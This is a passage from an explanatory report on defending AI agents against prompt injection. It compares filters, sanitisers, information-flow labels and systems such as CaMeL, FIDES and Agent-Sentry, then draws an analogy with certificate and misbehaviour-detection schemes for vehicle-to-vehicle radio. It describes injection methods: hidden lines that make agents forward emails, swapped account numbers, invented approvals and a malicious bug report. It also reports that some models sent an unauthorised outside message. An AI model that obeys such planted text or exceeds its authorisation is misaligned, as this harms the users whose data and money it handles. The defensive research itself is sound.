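In a June 2026 test on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs, the best trio of inexpensive models missed 4 harmful inputs and blocked no harmless ones. A single, more expensive model missed 3. These are strong results, but zero false positives in 295 cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The harmless conversations were also attacked ones with the injections removed, so they probably contained little innocent discussion of attacks.

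Such discussion is a known source of false positives. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added a detector that compares new text with known attacks, allowing for synonyms. On one public test, the detector raised the F1 score from 0.03 to 0.38 without blocking any more of the 56 harmless samples. But on a second set of 339 harmless texts, chosen because they used words common in attacks, it raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

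A gate has to accept or reject the whole text, while a sanitiser removes only the part that looks like an attack. On the router page, a sanitiser could delete the hidden line and leave the instructions for resetting the router.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of content inspection in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. After each tool call, a second language model receives the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove any suspected injection. The agent sees only the rewritten text. Unlike the basic score *f*(*d*), the second model's decision depends on the user's request as well as the document.

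The researchers tried the sanitiser on four public benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with sanitiser | Tasks completed when not under attack, without and with sanitiser |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% → 16.3% | 72.8% → 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% → 0.3% | Not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 59.1% |

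In the paper's summary, the researchers claim "perfect security" on all four, but the 16.3% on Agent Security Bench contradicts this. They explain that some of the attackers' tools there did nothing harmful, so the sanitiser left them alone, but the benchmark counted any use of them as a successful attack. They also report no false positives, but when they examined nine tasks that had gone worse with the sanitiser, they found that it had removed information the agent needed in two of them.

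Bhagwatkar and colleagues are themselves wary of the scores. Agent Security Bench gave agents the attackers' tools even when the agents had not selected them. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent could also get full marks for usefulness on this benchmark by calling every ordinary tool, even if it didn't complete the task. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

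The attacks were also weak. Many used fixed tags or stock phrases that a language model can easily spot, and attacks tuned to the sanitiser succeeded more often. The researchers advise against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in security evaluations, and offer a corrected version of AgentDojo. Their results show that a simple filter can stop the standard attacks with a modest loss of usefulness, which is a reason to install one but not to rely on it alone.

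### Form and truth

Critics say filters judge how a text looks, not whether it is true. This is a fair criticism of keyword rules and quality filters, since a fluent lie can pass both. Detectors that look for the usual wording of an attack have a related weakness. Munirathinam's pattern-matching rules caught about 92% of injections that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections that lacked such phrases.

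Checking whether text is true would not detect some harms, though. An instruction to forward someone's emails is neither true nor false, and a filter for hazardous biology is meant to catch accurate text. Such a filter has to recognise the subject, which trained classifiers can do fairly well.

The criticism applies to sanitisers when the attack is a false fact, such as the changed helpline number on the copied router page. A model acting as judge can do better when it already knows the answer. It may well know that Greg Wise played Willoughby, but it is unlikely to know a small company's telephone number.

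Knowledge-base checks test whether claims are true, as far as their reference material allows. Bixonimania, the invented eye condition, would have been easy to catch by inspection because the text said it was made up. Even without that admission, a check against a database of recognised diseases would have flagged the condition as unknown, but it would also flag the first paper on a real disease.

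## The case for limiting what untrusted text can cause

Allowlists and filters both control which texts a model may read. Some security researchers would instead rely mainly on limiting what an agent can do after reading. An agent that handles email or searches the web has to read strangers' text to be useful, and no filter catches every attack. These researchers would let the agent read the text, record where it came from, and block certain actions if untrusted text could have influenced them.

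Under this approach, the router customer's agent can open the help page that contains the hidden line. If the line causes the model to try to forward her emails, software outside the model blocks the message because the model has read an untrusted page. Someone still has to list the trusted sources, but the agent can also read unlisted ones, as long as they don't influence its actions.

### How integrity labels combine

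Each piece of data has an integrity label that records how much it is trusted. The rule for combining labels comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks how data moves through a program. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents.

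A lattice is a set of labels with an order, in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔. The join is the lowest label that is at or above both. The simplest integrity lattice has only T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with U above T because it carries more restrictions. Its joins are:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

Data derived from several inputs therefore takes the lowest integrity among them, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy.

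A label can also be a set of people. Suppose Ana and Ben can read and edit one file, and Ben and Carl can read and edit another. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, so a summary of both files is labeled with the union of the two sets, which is Ana, Ben and Carl. A confidentiality label lists everyone who may read the data, so the summary is labeled with the intersection, which is Ben alone.

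Suppose Maya tells her agent to pay her plumber £180, using the account number in his email. Her bank-transfer tool accepts only calls labelled T.

| Step | Data | Label or result |
|---|---|---|
| Maya makes her request | "Pay the plumber £180" | T |
| The agent opens the email | The account number and everything else in the email | U |
| The model reads both | The model's whole context | T ⊔ U = U |
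| The model proposes a transfer | The tool call, including amount and account number | U |
| Software checks the call before running it | The transfer tool requires T | Blocked |

No wording in the email can change this result, because the label depends only on where the email came from. For the same reason, the software blocks the payment even if the email is genuine.

The labels in this example are also cruder than they need to be. The £180 came from Maya, but it became untrusted because the model had read the email before proposing the transfer. A system with finer labels could keep the amount at T and mark only the account number as U. The transfer would still fail if the policy required a trusted recipient, but it would go through if the account number came from Maya's saved payees.

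### CaMeL

The plan stays trusted only if the model that makes it does not read the email. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system built on this pattern. CaMeL's privileged model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program to carry out the request (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). For Maya, the program would fetch the plumber's email, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and transfer £180 to that account. Ordinary software runs the program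 and keeps the account number in a variable that the privileged model never sees.

If the email contains an instruction to forward Maya's inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no way to send anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The text the agent reads can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. This property is called control-flow integrity.

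The email can still corrupt the data, for example by making the quarantined model return a thief's account number. CaMeL therefore attaches tags called capabilities to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two kinds of capabilities. Sources record where a value came from, and Readers record who may see it. Before each tool call, the software checks these tags against the operator's policies. One policy might block payment to an account number that came from an email, and another might stop private data from going to anyone not listed as a reader.

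Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL's security has held up in tests on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's released code to run on all of AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

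Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL can do vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an agent without it. In the *SecureClaw* test, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on, about half as many as the paper's own agent. With the checks off, CaMeL did about as well as that agent, so the checks seem to reduce task completion more than the two-model design does. Designers of competing systems ran both tests, and they had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL.

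### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses each action after receiving the result of the last one, whereas CaMeL writes its program before reading anything. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than what the planning model has already read, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. If the user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to a colleague, the decision to send and the choice of recipient stay at T (trusted). Only the message body is U (untrusted), and a policy can allow the agent to send it.

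Sometimes the next step depends on what the data contains. Suppose the user wants the agent to check her emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to her calendar. FIDES can ask a quarantined model whether there is a request and restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't fit an instruction into it. A policy can therefore let this one bit of untrusted information influence the plan while keeping out free text. A second query then copies the meeting's details into a variable for the calendar tool.

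Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. What FIDES adds to the checks is therefore a greater ability to get work done. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack:

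| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks comes from comparing the last two columns. FIDES's completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. With o1, a stronger model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points, and current models are much stronger than o1. But in most of the failures with GPT-4o, the policy was working as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids however good the model is.

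The perfect security score also depended on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels matched the attacks exactly. In practice, a developer has to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, like the bot in the Cline attack. A malicious report tells the agent to open a file of passwords and post the contents publicly. The agent can open the file, but the contents are labeled "private" and the commenting tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the post or asks a person to approve it. If the report instead tells the agent to change a file, FIDES blocks the change because the report is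 untrusted.

Microsoft lists some limitations. Once an untrusted item enters the agent's context, everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats the tool's output as trusted and public. This default is more permissive than an allowlist, which blocks anything that isn't listed. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

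### Learning which actions to allow

A strict policy blocks Maya's payment even though she asked for it. Two systems from 2026 also track sources, but they learn from past examples when to allow such an action.

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, report that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. Their own system records whether each detail of a proposed action came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted tool, then applies up to three checks. First, a classifier trained on earlier runs assesses the sequence of actions and the sources of the details, without interpreting any text the agent retrieved. If the result is uncertain, the system checks whether sensitive details, such as account numbers, are on an allowlist built from earlier legitimate runs. A language model judges the remaining cases.

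If Maya has never paid this plumber, her payment would probably reach the judge. The judge receives her request and an excerpt from the email, and checks whether the account number appears in ordinary content or in a passage that contains instructions. It should approve a normal bill and reject one that ends with an instruction to use a different account. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that a forged bill may get through if it looks just like a real one.

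Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks in the researchers' own collection of 5,380 recorded runs, and the judge decided only 3.1% of actions. When hand-written rules replaced the trained classifier, the judge decided 31.0% of actions and the system allowed only 89.3% of legitimate runs. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry allowed about 95% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

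These figures suggest that Agent-Sentry blocks much less useful work than a strict policy, but it lets some attacks through. The researchers tested it on recordings, so no attacker could respond to the defence. The agent also keeps its own record of sources, which it might misreport after an attack. Agent-Sentry partly guards against this by searching the untrusted text for the values the agent used.

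*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each action an agent proposes with an alternative. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice lists account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can authorize the recipient. Blocking the payment to C would stop the theft but leave the invoice unpaid, so PROVISO should choose to pay B. It makes this choice with a small neural network, not a hand-written rule. The network learns from past outcomes which of two actions is likely to be both safe and useful.

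With PROVISO, attackers achieved their goal in 0.28% of cases on AgentDojo, and the agent completed 87.63% of tasks when not under attack. SecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist injections, completed one more task out of 97 but let 3.46% of attacks succeed. However, PROVISO had the advantage of choosing between two complete attempts at each task, both run in a copy of the environment, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than with a real bank account. Yan and colleagues also trained it separately for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed against it. In the AgentDojo test, outside text reached the network as part of the two attempts, without a separate source label, so the result provides little evidence about the value of tracking sources.

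### Source labels inside the model

The systems described so far keep their labels outside the language model. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a design called Provenance-Aware Transformers, which puts the labels inside the model. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. Ordinary attention has no separate signal for where a token came from.

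Zhang and colleagues give every token a ring number: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own words, 2 for the user's words and other permitted text, and 3 for untrusted text. The application assigns the numbers, and the model adds a learned signal for the ring to each token. The model also adjusts the attention score between tokens *i* and *j*:

*a*(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

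Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the model computes for the two tokens, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are their rings. The first term is ordinary attention, and the second, *B*, is a learned adjustment for each pair of rings. *B* starts out strongly negative for pairs where the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted text in ring 3, which greatly weakens that text's influence on the answer.

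With Llama 3 8B, the success rate of attacks fell from 32.5% to below 1% on a test that resembled the training data, and from between 17% and 24% to almost zero on three other tests. Even attacks tuned with full access to the model's parameters succeeded less than 2% of the time. When the researchers set *B* to zero after training, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, so the defence depends on this term. On ordinary requests, three of the four models tested gave answers about as good as before, while Mistral's got worse.

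Because the labels affect everything the model writes, this design could protect a summary as well as an action. But it suppresses useful facts in ring 3 along with instructions. If the application put the plumber's whole email in ring 3, the model might be unable to use his account number. This problem didn't arise in the training data or the matching test, where only the planted words were in ring 3 and the surrounding text was in ring 2. A real application can label text as coming from an email but can't identify which sentence an attacker wrote. Zhang and colleagues say their design provides a guarantee, but a few attacks succeeded, so it only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

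### False summaries and bad advice

Checking an agent's actions doesn't help when the harm is in what it writes. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send as planned. Sequeira and Iqbal say that false summaries and phishing links in an agent's answers are outside what Agent-Sentry tries to stop. If the router customer's agent gives her the false helpline number from the copied page, she may call it herself, and there is no later tool call for the software to block.

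Costa and colleagues reply that an operator could require a message's content to be trusted as well, but then the agent could no longer send anyone a summary of an outside email. The application could also show the customer that the number came from an unlisted site, though this would help only if she heeded the warning.

Microsoft suggests that developers don't need FIDES if the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer. That is reasonable for an assistant that recommends films, but a wrong answer from a medical chatbot can injure someone. The chatbot's operator still needs to control its sources or check its claims.

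### Useful work that strict rules block

The usual remedy for the loss of useful work is to let a person approve blocked actions. Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many such requests stop reading them. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the software needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. Maya would get one question, whether to pay this new account, but she can answer it properly only if she knows the plumber's real account number or rings him to check.

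Another reply is that many agents don't need to do everything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) proposes safer designs which, in a passage Willison quotes, it says deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A company whose agent only matches invoices to orders may lose little from such limits. They are much harder to accept for a personal assistant, which people buy because it can do many things.

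### When the agent has to rely on a claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to the idea of separating data from instructions. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the agent should pay only if the approval is real. A system that stops the email from influencing any action will refuse the refund even if it was approved.

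Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what conditions it may be shared. They extend the theory to agents' actions and argue that many injections work by giving the agent false information about one of these points.

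In one test, an email assistant had instructions only to summarise messages, while another model repeatedly rewrote the messages to try to make it send a reply. The rewritten emails worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message in which the user gave permission.

This result is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears, because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested classifiers and language models but not CaMeL or FIDES. FIDES would label the invented message untrusted because it arrived in an email, and a policy that let only trusted data trigger a reply would block the attack. The researchers say the successful attacks exploited the lack of verifiable provenance, and labels are meant to supply that provenance.

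In another experiment, a colleague who is authorised to request certain internal tasks sends the agent one such task, along with an unauthorised request to write to an outside company. This case is harder for labels to handle, because both requests are labelled T if the colleague counts as a trusted source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the company 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. Telling the agents that outside messages needed approval cut the rate to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A policy on the email tool could enforce the same limit without relying on the model.

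Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a general argument that some errors are unavoidable. Two situations can look identical to the agent even though the department head approved the refund in one and an attacker invented the approval in the other. The agent must then pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so any policy that lowers one raises the other.

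The argument is sound, but it applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and recommend that software outside the model check claims against reliable records. Here, the agent could look for the approval in the company's expense system and pay the refund if the approval is there. They argue that attackers can always invent claims that no available check covers. For those claims, the operator has to decide which error would do less harm. It would probably be worth refusing an unverified payment, but not an unverified request to move a meeting by half an hour.

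## What a valid certificate proves: messages between vehicles

An agent that reads in an email that someone has approved a refund often has nothing to check the claim against. Cars that exchange safety messages by radio are better placed, because an authority has vetted the sending devices and other cars can also see the road that the messages describe. The designers of these networks combined an allowlist of devices with inspection of their messages.

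Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, lets cars exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment such as traffic lights. The radio usually reaches 100 to 500 metres, so a car can detect a vehicle that is out of its cameras' view. Each car broadcasts a safety message up to ten times a second, giving the time and the car's position, speed and recent path. A car that receives the message can warn its driver of a likely collision.

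Each car signs its messages, because anyone with a radio could otherwise send fake ones. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the SCMS, a design for issuing and revoking the certificates that signing requires across the United States.

### Enrolment and pseudonyms

A device must first enrol in a secure setting, where it receives the certificates it needs to check other cars' messages. It also receives its own enrolment certificate, which the system issues only to certified types of device. The device shows this certificate to the SCMS when it asks for the certificates it will use on the road.

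If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with enough radio receivers could follow its owner. The SCMS therefore issues pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier, and cars switch between them often, for example every five minutes. It also divides the work so that no single organisation can track a car. The registration authority knows which device is requesting certificates but can't read the ones it passes on. The authority that creates the certificates doesn't know who receives them, because the registration authority shuffles together requests from many cars.

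In an earlier US trial, each certificate was valid for its own five-minute period. A car would need 105,120 of these a year, and more than 300,000 to go three years without fetching new ones. Over 95% would go unused, because the average commuter travels for less than an hour a day. Brecht and colleagues instead made each certificate valid for a week and gave each car at least 20 at a time. That comes to 1,040 a year for each car, or about 300 billion for 300 million vehicles. The largest certificate system they knew of, which serves payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion a year.

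This saves storage but creates a weakness. An honest car uses one of its 20 certificates at a time, but an attacker who controls the device can use them all at once. Nearby cars would then receive messages from what seem to be 20 vehicles, each with its own position, speed and valid signature. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The receivers can't tell that the 20 certificates belong to one device, because the pseudonyms protect drivers by hiding that link. The five-minute certificates didn't have this problem, since only one was valid at any moment.

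### Revoking thousands of certificates at once

A car with a three-year supply holds about 3,000 certificates. If the SCMS listed them one by one whenever it revoked a car, the list would soon be too long to send out. Brecht and colleagues solved this by giving every certificate a linkage value that looks random to other cars.

Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, help to produce these values. Each chooses a secret random seed for the car and replaces it every week by hashing it:

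*x*(*i*) = *H*(*a*, *x*(*i* − 1))

Here *x*(*i*) is the seed for week *i*, *H* is a hash function and *a* is the linkage authority's identifier. From that week's seed, each linkage authority computes a value *p*(*i*, *j*) for the car's *j*th certificate. The authority that creates the certificate combines the two:

*v*(*i*, *j*) = *p*₁(*i*, *j*) ⊕ *p*₂(*i*, *j*)

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ.

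To revoke a car from week 30 onwards, the SCMS publishes the car's two seeds for that week. Other cars can hash these to get the seeds for week 31, week 32 and so on, compute the car's linkage values and reject any certificate that contains one. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the car's journeys before week 30 stay private. Neither linkage authority can track the car alone, because each knows only one of the two values that go into *v*.

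A list of 10,000 revoked devices takes up about 400 kilobytes. Cars would get it from roadside equipment, a mobile network or passing cars. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the list to the whole Zurich area within a few hours. A car keeps accepting messages from a revoked device until it receives the list.

### Correctly signed and false

*Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2018) points out that certificates keep out only people who have no valid keys. *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, describes how a false message can still carry a valid signature. A thief may steal a device's keys, or an attacker may alter the device's software so that it changes the data before signing. A sensor may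 also be faulty, as when satellite positioning fails in a tunnel and a car that nobody has tampered with reports the wrong place.

Brecht and colleagues planned for such messages from the start. A risk assessment for the project had found that the main danger was drivers switching the system off after too many false warnings. V2X helps only if most cars take part, so this could make it useless for everyone. The assessment found no direct risk to life, but only on the assumption that messages would produce warnings and never control the car. Cars that brake or accelerate in response to a message need stronger protection.

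### Checking messages against the road

The receiving car makes the first check. If a message puts a vehicle 50 metres further along the road than it was a tenth of a second earlier, the vehicle would have to be travelling at 500 metres per second, so the receiving car can reject the message without knowing anything about the sender. 5GAA describes a fuller check, in which software predicts where each nearby vehicle should be and compares its messages with maps and the receiving car's own sensors. Features of the radio signal can also help, since they may be harder to fake than the numbers in the message.

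Engineers call this misbehaviour detection, and the term covers unintentional faults as well as attacks. Van der Heijden and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary network security tools, which classify traffic as harmless or malicious. Misbehaviour detection checks whether a message is correct, meaning that it matches the real world.

Small falsehoods are harder to detect. Brecht and colleagues give the example of an attacker who shifts a car's reported position three metres to the left, which would set off warnings in oncoming cars. Those cars could save the suspicious messages and send them, with the certificates attached, to a central misbehaviour authority. If several cars reported the device, the authority would investigate and perhaps revoke it.

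Pseudonyms make the investigation harder, because complaints about five certificates may concern five cars or only one. The misbehaviour authority can ask a linkage authority whether two certificates belong to the same device, but it doesn't learn which device it is. Brecht and colleagues recommend limiting the number of these requests and auditing the records, since a misbehaviour authority with unlimited access could track drivers. Europe's certificate system has no linkage authorities, so investigators there need another method.

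In 2022, 5GAA judged that much of this work was unfinished. Researchers had tested detectors against only 20 types of attack, all involving the regular status message. Nobody had settled how much evidence the misbehaviour authority should require before revoking a car.

### Turning the checks against honest cars

Misbehaviour detection also gives attackers new targets. 5GAA lists false accusations meant to get honest cars revoked, floods of bogus reports that overload the misbehaviour authority, and messages designed to stay just below a detector's threshold. An attacker with 20 identities can make a false accusation look like reports from 20 independent witnesses. Making reporters accountable would help, but it could also expose where they have been. A successful false accusation would do lasting damage, because in the SCMS design a revoked device can return only by repeating the secure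 set-up.

Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested a way of evading detectors. Data from vehicles often has gaps because sensors fail or buildings block the signal. The simulated attacker filled these gaps with values chosen to look statistically normal. The attack worked 58% to 78% of the time against a detector that had learned by trial and error to judge sequences of messages, and 0.3% to 35% of the time against a simpler detector built from decision trees. The first detector had generally coped better with ordinary gaps, and its accuracy stayed at about 90% during the attack, so an operator who looked only at accuracy could miss the problem. The researchers tested the attack only on messages with random false speeds.

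False accusations are more dangerous when many attackers cooperate. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, simulated 150 vehicles that reported road hazards and rated one another's reports. A central authority combined the ratings into a trust score for each vehicle and revoked those whose scores stayed low. The most strategic attackers reported minor hazards honestly to build trust, then denied that serious ones existed.

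IPEK, the scoring system tested in the simulation, lowers trust faster than it restores it. If a car sends two false reports about the most serious kind of hazard, another car's rating of it falls from a neutral 0.5 to below 0.1. It then takes five correct reports about equally serious hazards to bring the rating back. IPEK also gives less weight to any vehicle whose ratings regularly differ from the median rating.

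The table gives average results for attackers who lied only about serious hazards. In the harder version of the test, they attacked through both channels, also rating honest vehicles at zero and each other at one.

| Share of attackers | Lying in reports only: attackers revoked | Lying in reports only: honest vehicles revoked | Both channels: attackers revoked | Both channels: honest vehicles revoked |
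|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.6% | 1.3% | 93.8% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 94.8% | 0.9% | 89.5% | 7.8% |
| 35% | Not tested | Not tested | 59.3% | 41.8% |
| 40% | 95.5% | 0.7% | 35.1% | 67.9% |

When 40% of vehicles attacked through both channels, IPEK revoked honest vehicles at almost twice the rate it revoked attackers. Two rival scoring methods also became unusable when 35% to 40% of vehicles were attackers. The breakdown began when attackers made up about a third of all vehicles. Abasıkeleş-Turgut explains that once attackers are the majority of those rating a vehicle, their ratings set the median and IPEK starts to treat the honest minority as untrustworthy. Attackers can be the majority at some hazards well before they are the majority overall, which is probably why the breakdown begins nearer a third than a half.

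Attackers could make up a third of the apparent vehicles without controlling an unrealistic number of cars. The simulation gave every vehicle one fixed identity and left out both certificates and Sybil attacks. If each compromised device used all 20 of its pseudonyms while honest cars used one each, attackers would need only one in 41 real vehicles to reach a third. How well ratings work may therefore depend on whether the authority can tell which pseudonyms share a device.

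### The effect of a lie in a truthful message

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated 1,870 vehicles to study what happens when cars act on the messages they receive. Of these vehicles, 374 were attackers and 150 were honest cars that adjusted their speed in response to messages. The attackers had 76 ways of misleading them, including false speeds, repeated old messages and invented vehicles.

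In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it at 6.6 metres per second. This run, in which attackers falsified speed and related data, had 105 collisions, compared with 66 in a run without attacks. Several other groups of attacks made little difference to the total or coincided with fewer collisions.

Another sequence is more troubling for both certificates and content checks. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. An honest car, A, started moving in response and truthfully reported this in its next message. Less than a second after the false report, a second honest car, B, received A's message and also started moving. For the rest of the recorded sequence, B responded to A's genuine messages and not directly to the attacker's.

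The researchers had switched message security off, so the simulation did not test signatures or revocation. But signatures wouldn't have stopped an attacker with a valid certificate. A's message would also have passed a plausibility check, because A really was moving. The check would have had to catch the attacker's original message before A acted on it. Similarly, an honest AI agent can pass on the effect of a hidden instruction by acting on it and accurately reporting what it did.

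The simulation probably overstates how often such messages would cause crashes. Gaber and colleagues turned off the simulator's safe-speed check whenever a car was obeying a command based on messages, and they did not include misbehaviour detection. They also used only one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so differences of a few collisions mean little. The sequence with A and B is still good evidence that a lie can spread this way, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

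### How far the technology has got

The US government proposed in January 2017 to require V2X equipment in new cars and other light vehicles. When Brecht and colleagues described the SCMS in 2018, it was moving from research to trials, with a planned capacity of 300 million vehicles. By July 2025, the industry had moved on to rules for commercial use. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) covers how to verify the organisations and devices that receive certificates, and includes a role for accredited auditors. Europe's standards body issued a new version of its specification for cars' regular status messages in May 2026.

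These documents are evidence of preparation, but they contain little information about how many cars already send signed messages. The 2026 studies of misbehaviour all used simulated traffic or data, so it is still unclear how well the checks would work against determined attackers on real roads.

### Easier to check than a web page

The core of a vehicle's status message is a fixed set of fields, such as position, heading, speed, steering angle and vehicle size. Unlike ordinary text, these fields have no room for an instruction to forward someone's emails. They also limit what a sender can lie about, so engineers can write a test for each field.

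Those tests rely largely on physical evidence. A car can't be in two places at once, and a receiving car may be able to detect with its own sensors that a lane is empty. There is no comparable physical check for a wrong helpline number on a copied web page.

The allowlist is also more meaningful for vehicles because the SCMS gives certificates only to approved types of equipment, whereas almost anyone can get a certificate for a website by showing control of its domain name. Even so, the designers of the SCMS did not think certificates were enough. Web publishers go through no comparable approval, so an agent's developer has less reason than the SCMS designers did to rely on source checks alone.

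Some lies about traffic are still hard to test. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an attacker who reports a traffic jam that doesn't exist so that other drivers will leave the road clear. A car several kilometres away can't check the claim with its own sensors. If drivers slow down as they approach the supposed jam, they may cause a real one.

### Language models that read traffic messages

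Some V2X systems also carry ordinary text, in hazard warnings, roadside notices and companion apps. Researchers are exploring language models that summarise this text or help traffic operators make decisions, which would expose the models to prompt injection. Dewangan and Msahli (2026) propose a defence called Guarded-V2X in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*. They assume that the SCMS reliably identifies senders, but that a certified sender may be malicious. The models they consider advise people and do not steer or brake.

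Guarded-V2X first screens incoming text with fixed rules and a small classifier. The main language model can look up information only in an allowlist of signed documents, and it must answer in a fixed format that software can check before the system acts. Several judges then vote on the proposed action. They receive only details such as its type and risk score, not the original text, so an instruction in that text can't reach them directly.

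The evidence for this design is weak. The complete system accepted none of 500 simulated attacks, many of them spread over two messages, but unprotected models accepted only three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also claims an improvement of 34.1 percentage points over GPT-4.5-Turbo, which is impossible if that model failed in only 0.6% of cases. On simpler attacks that put the instruction in a single message, the unprotected models failed every time, and an early version of Guarded-V2X with only some of its layers still failed 55% to 58% of the time. The checks were fast enough for the intended use, taking at most 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

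A prompt filter also has little to detect when a certified sender lies. A notice that a bridge is closed contains no instruction to the model, whether the notice is true or false. To catch the lie, the system would need evidence from the bridge, such as traffic camera footage or messages from cars that have just crossed it.

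## What a valid certificate proves: websites

Websites use the same kind of certificate chain as vehicles do, but a site's owner can often get a certificate for free within minutes. This helped encryption spread to most of the web, including phishing pages, which imitate banks and other businesses to steal passwords and card numbers.

### How a browser accepts a site

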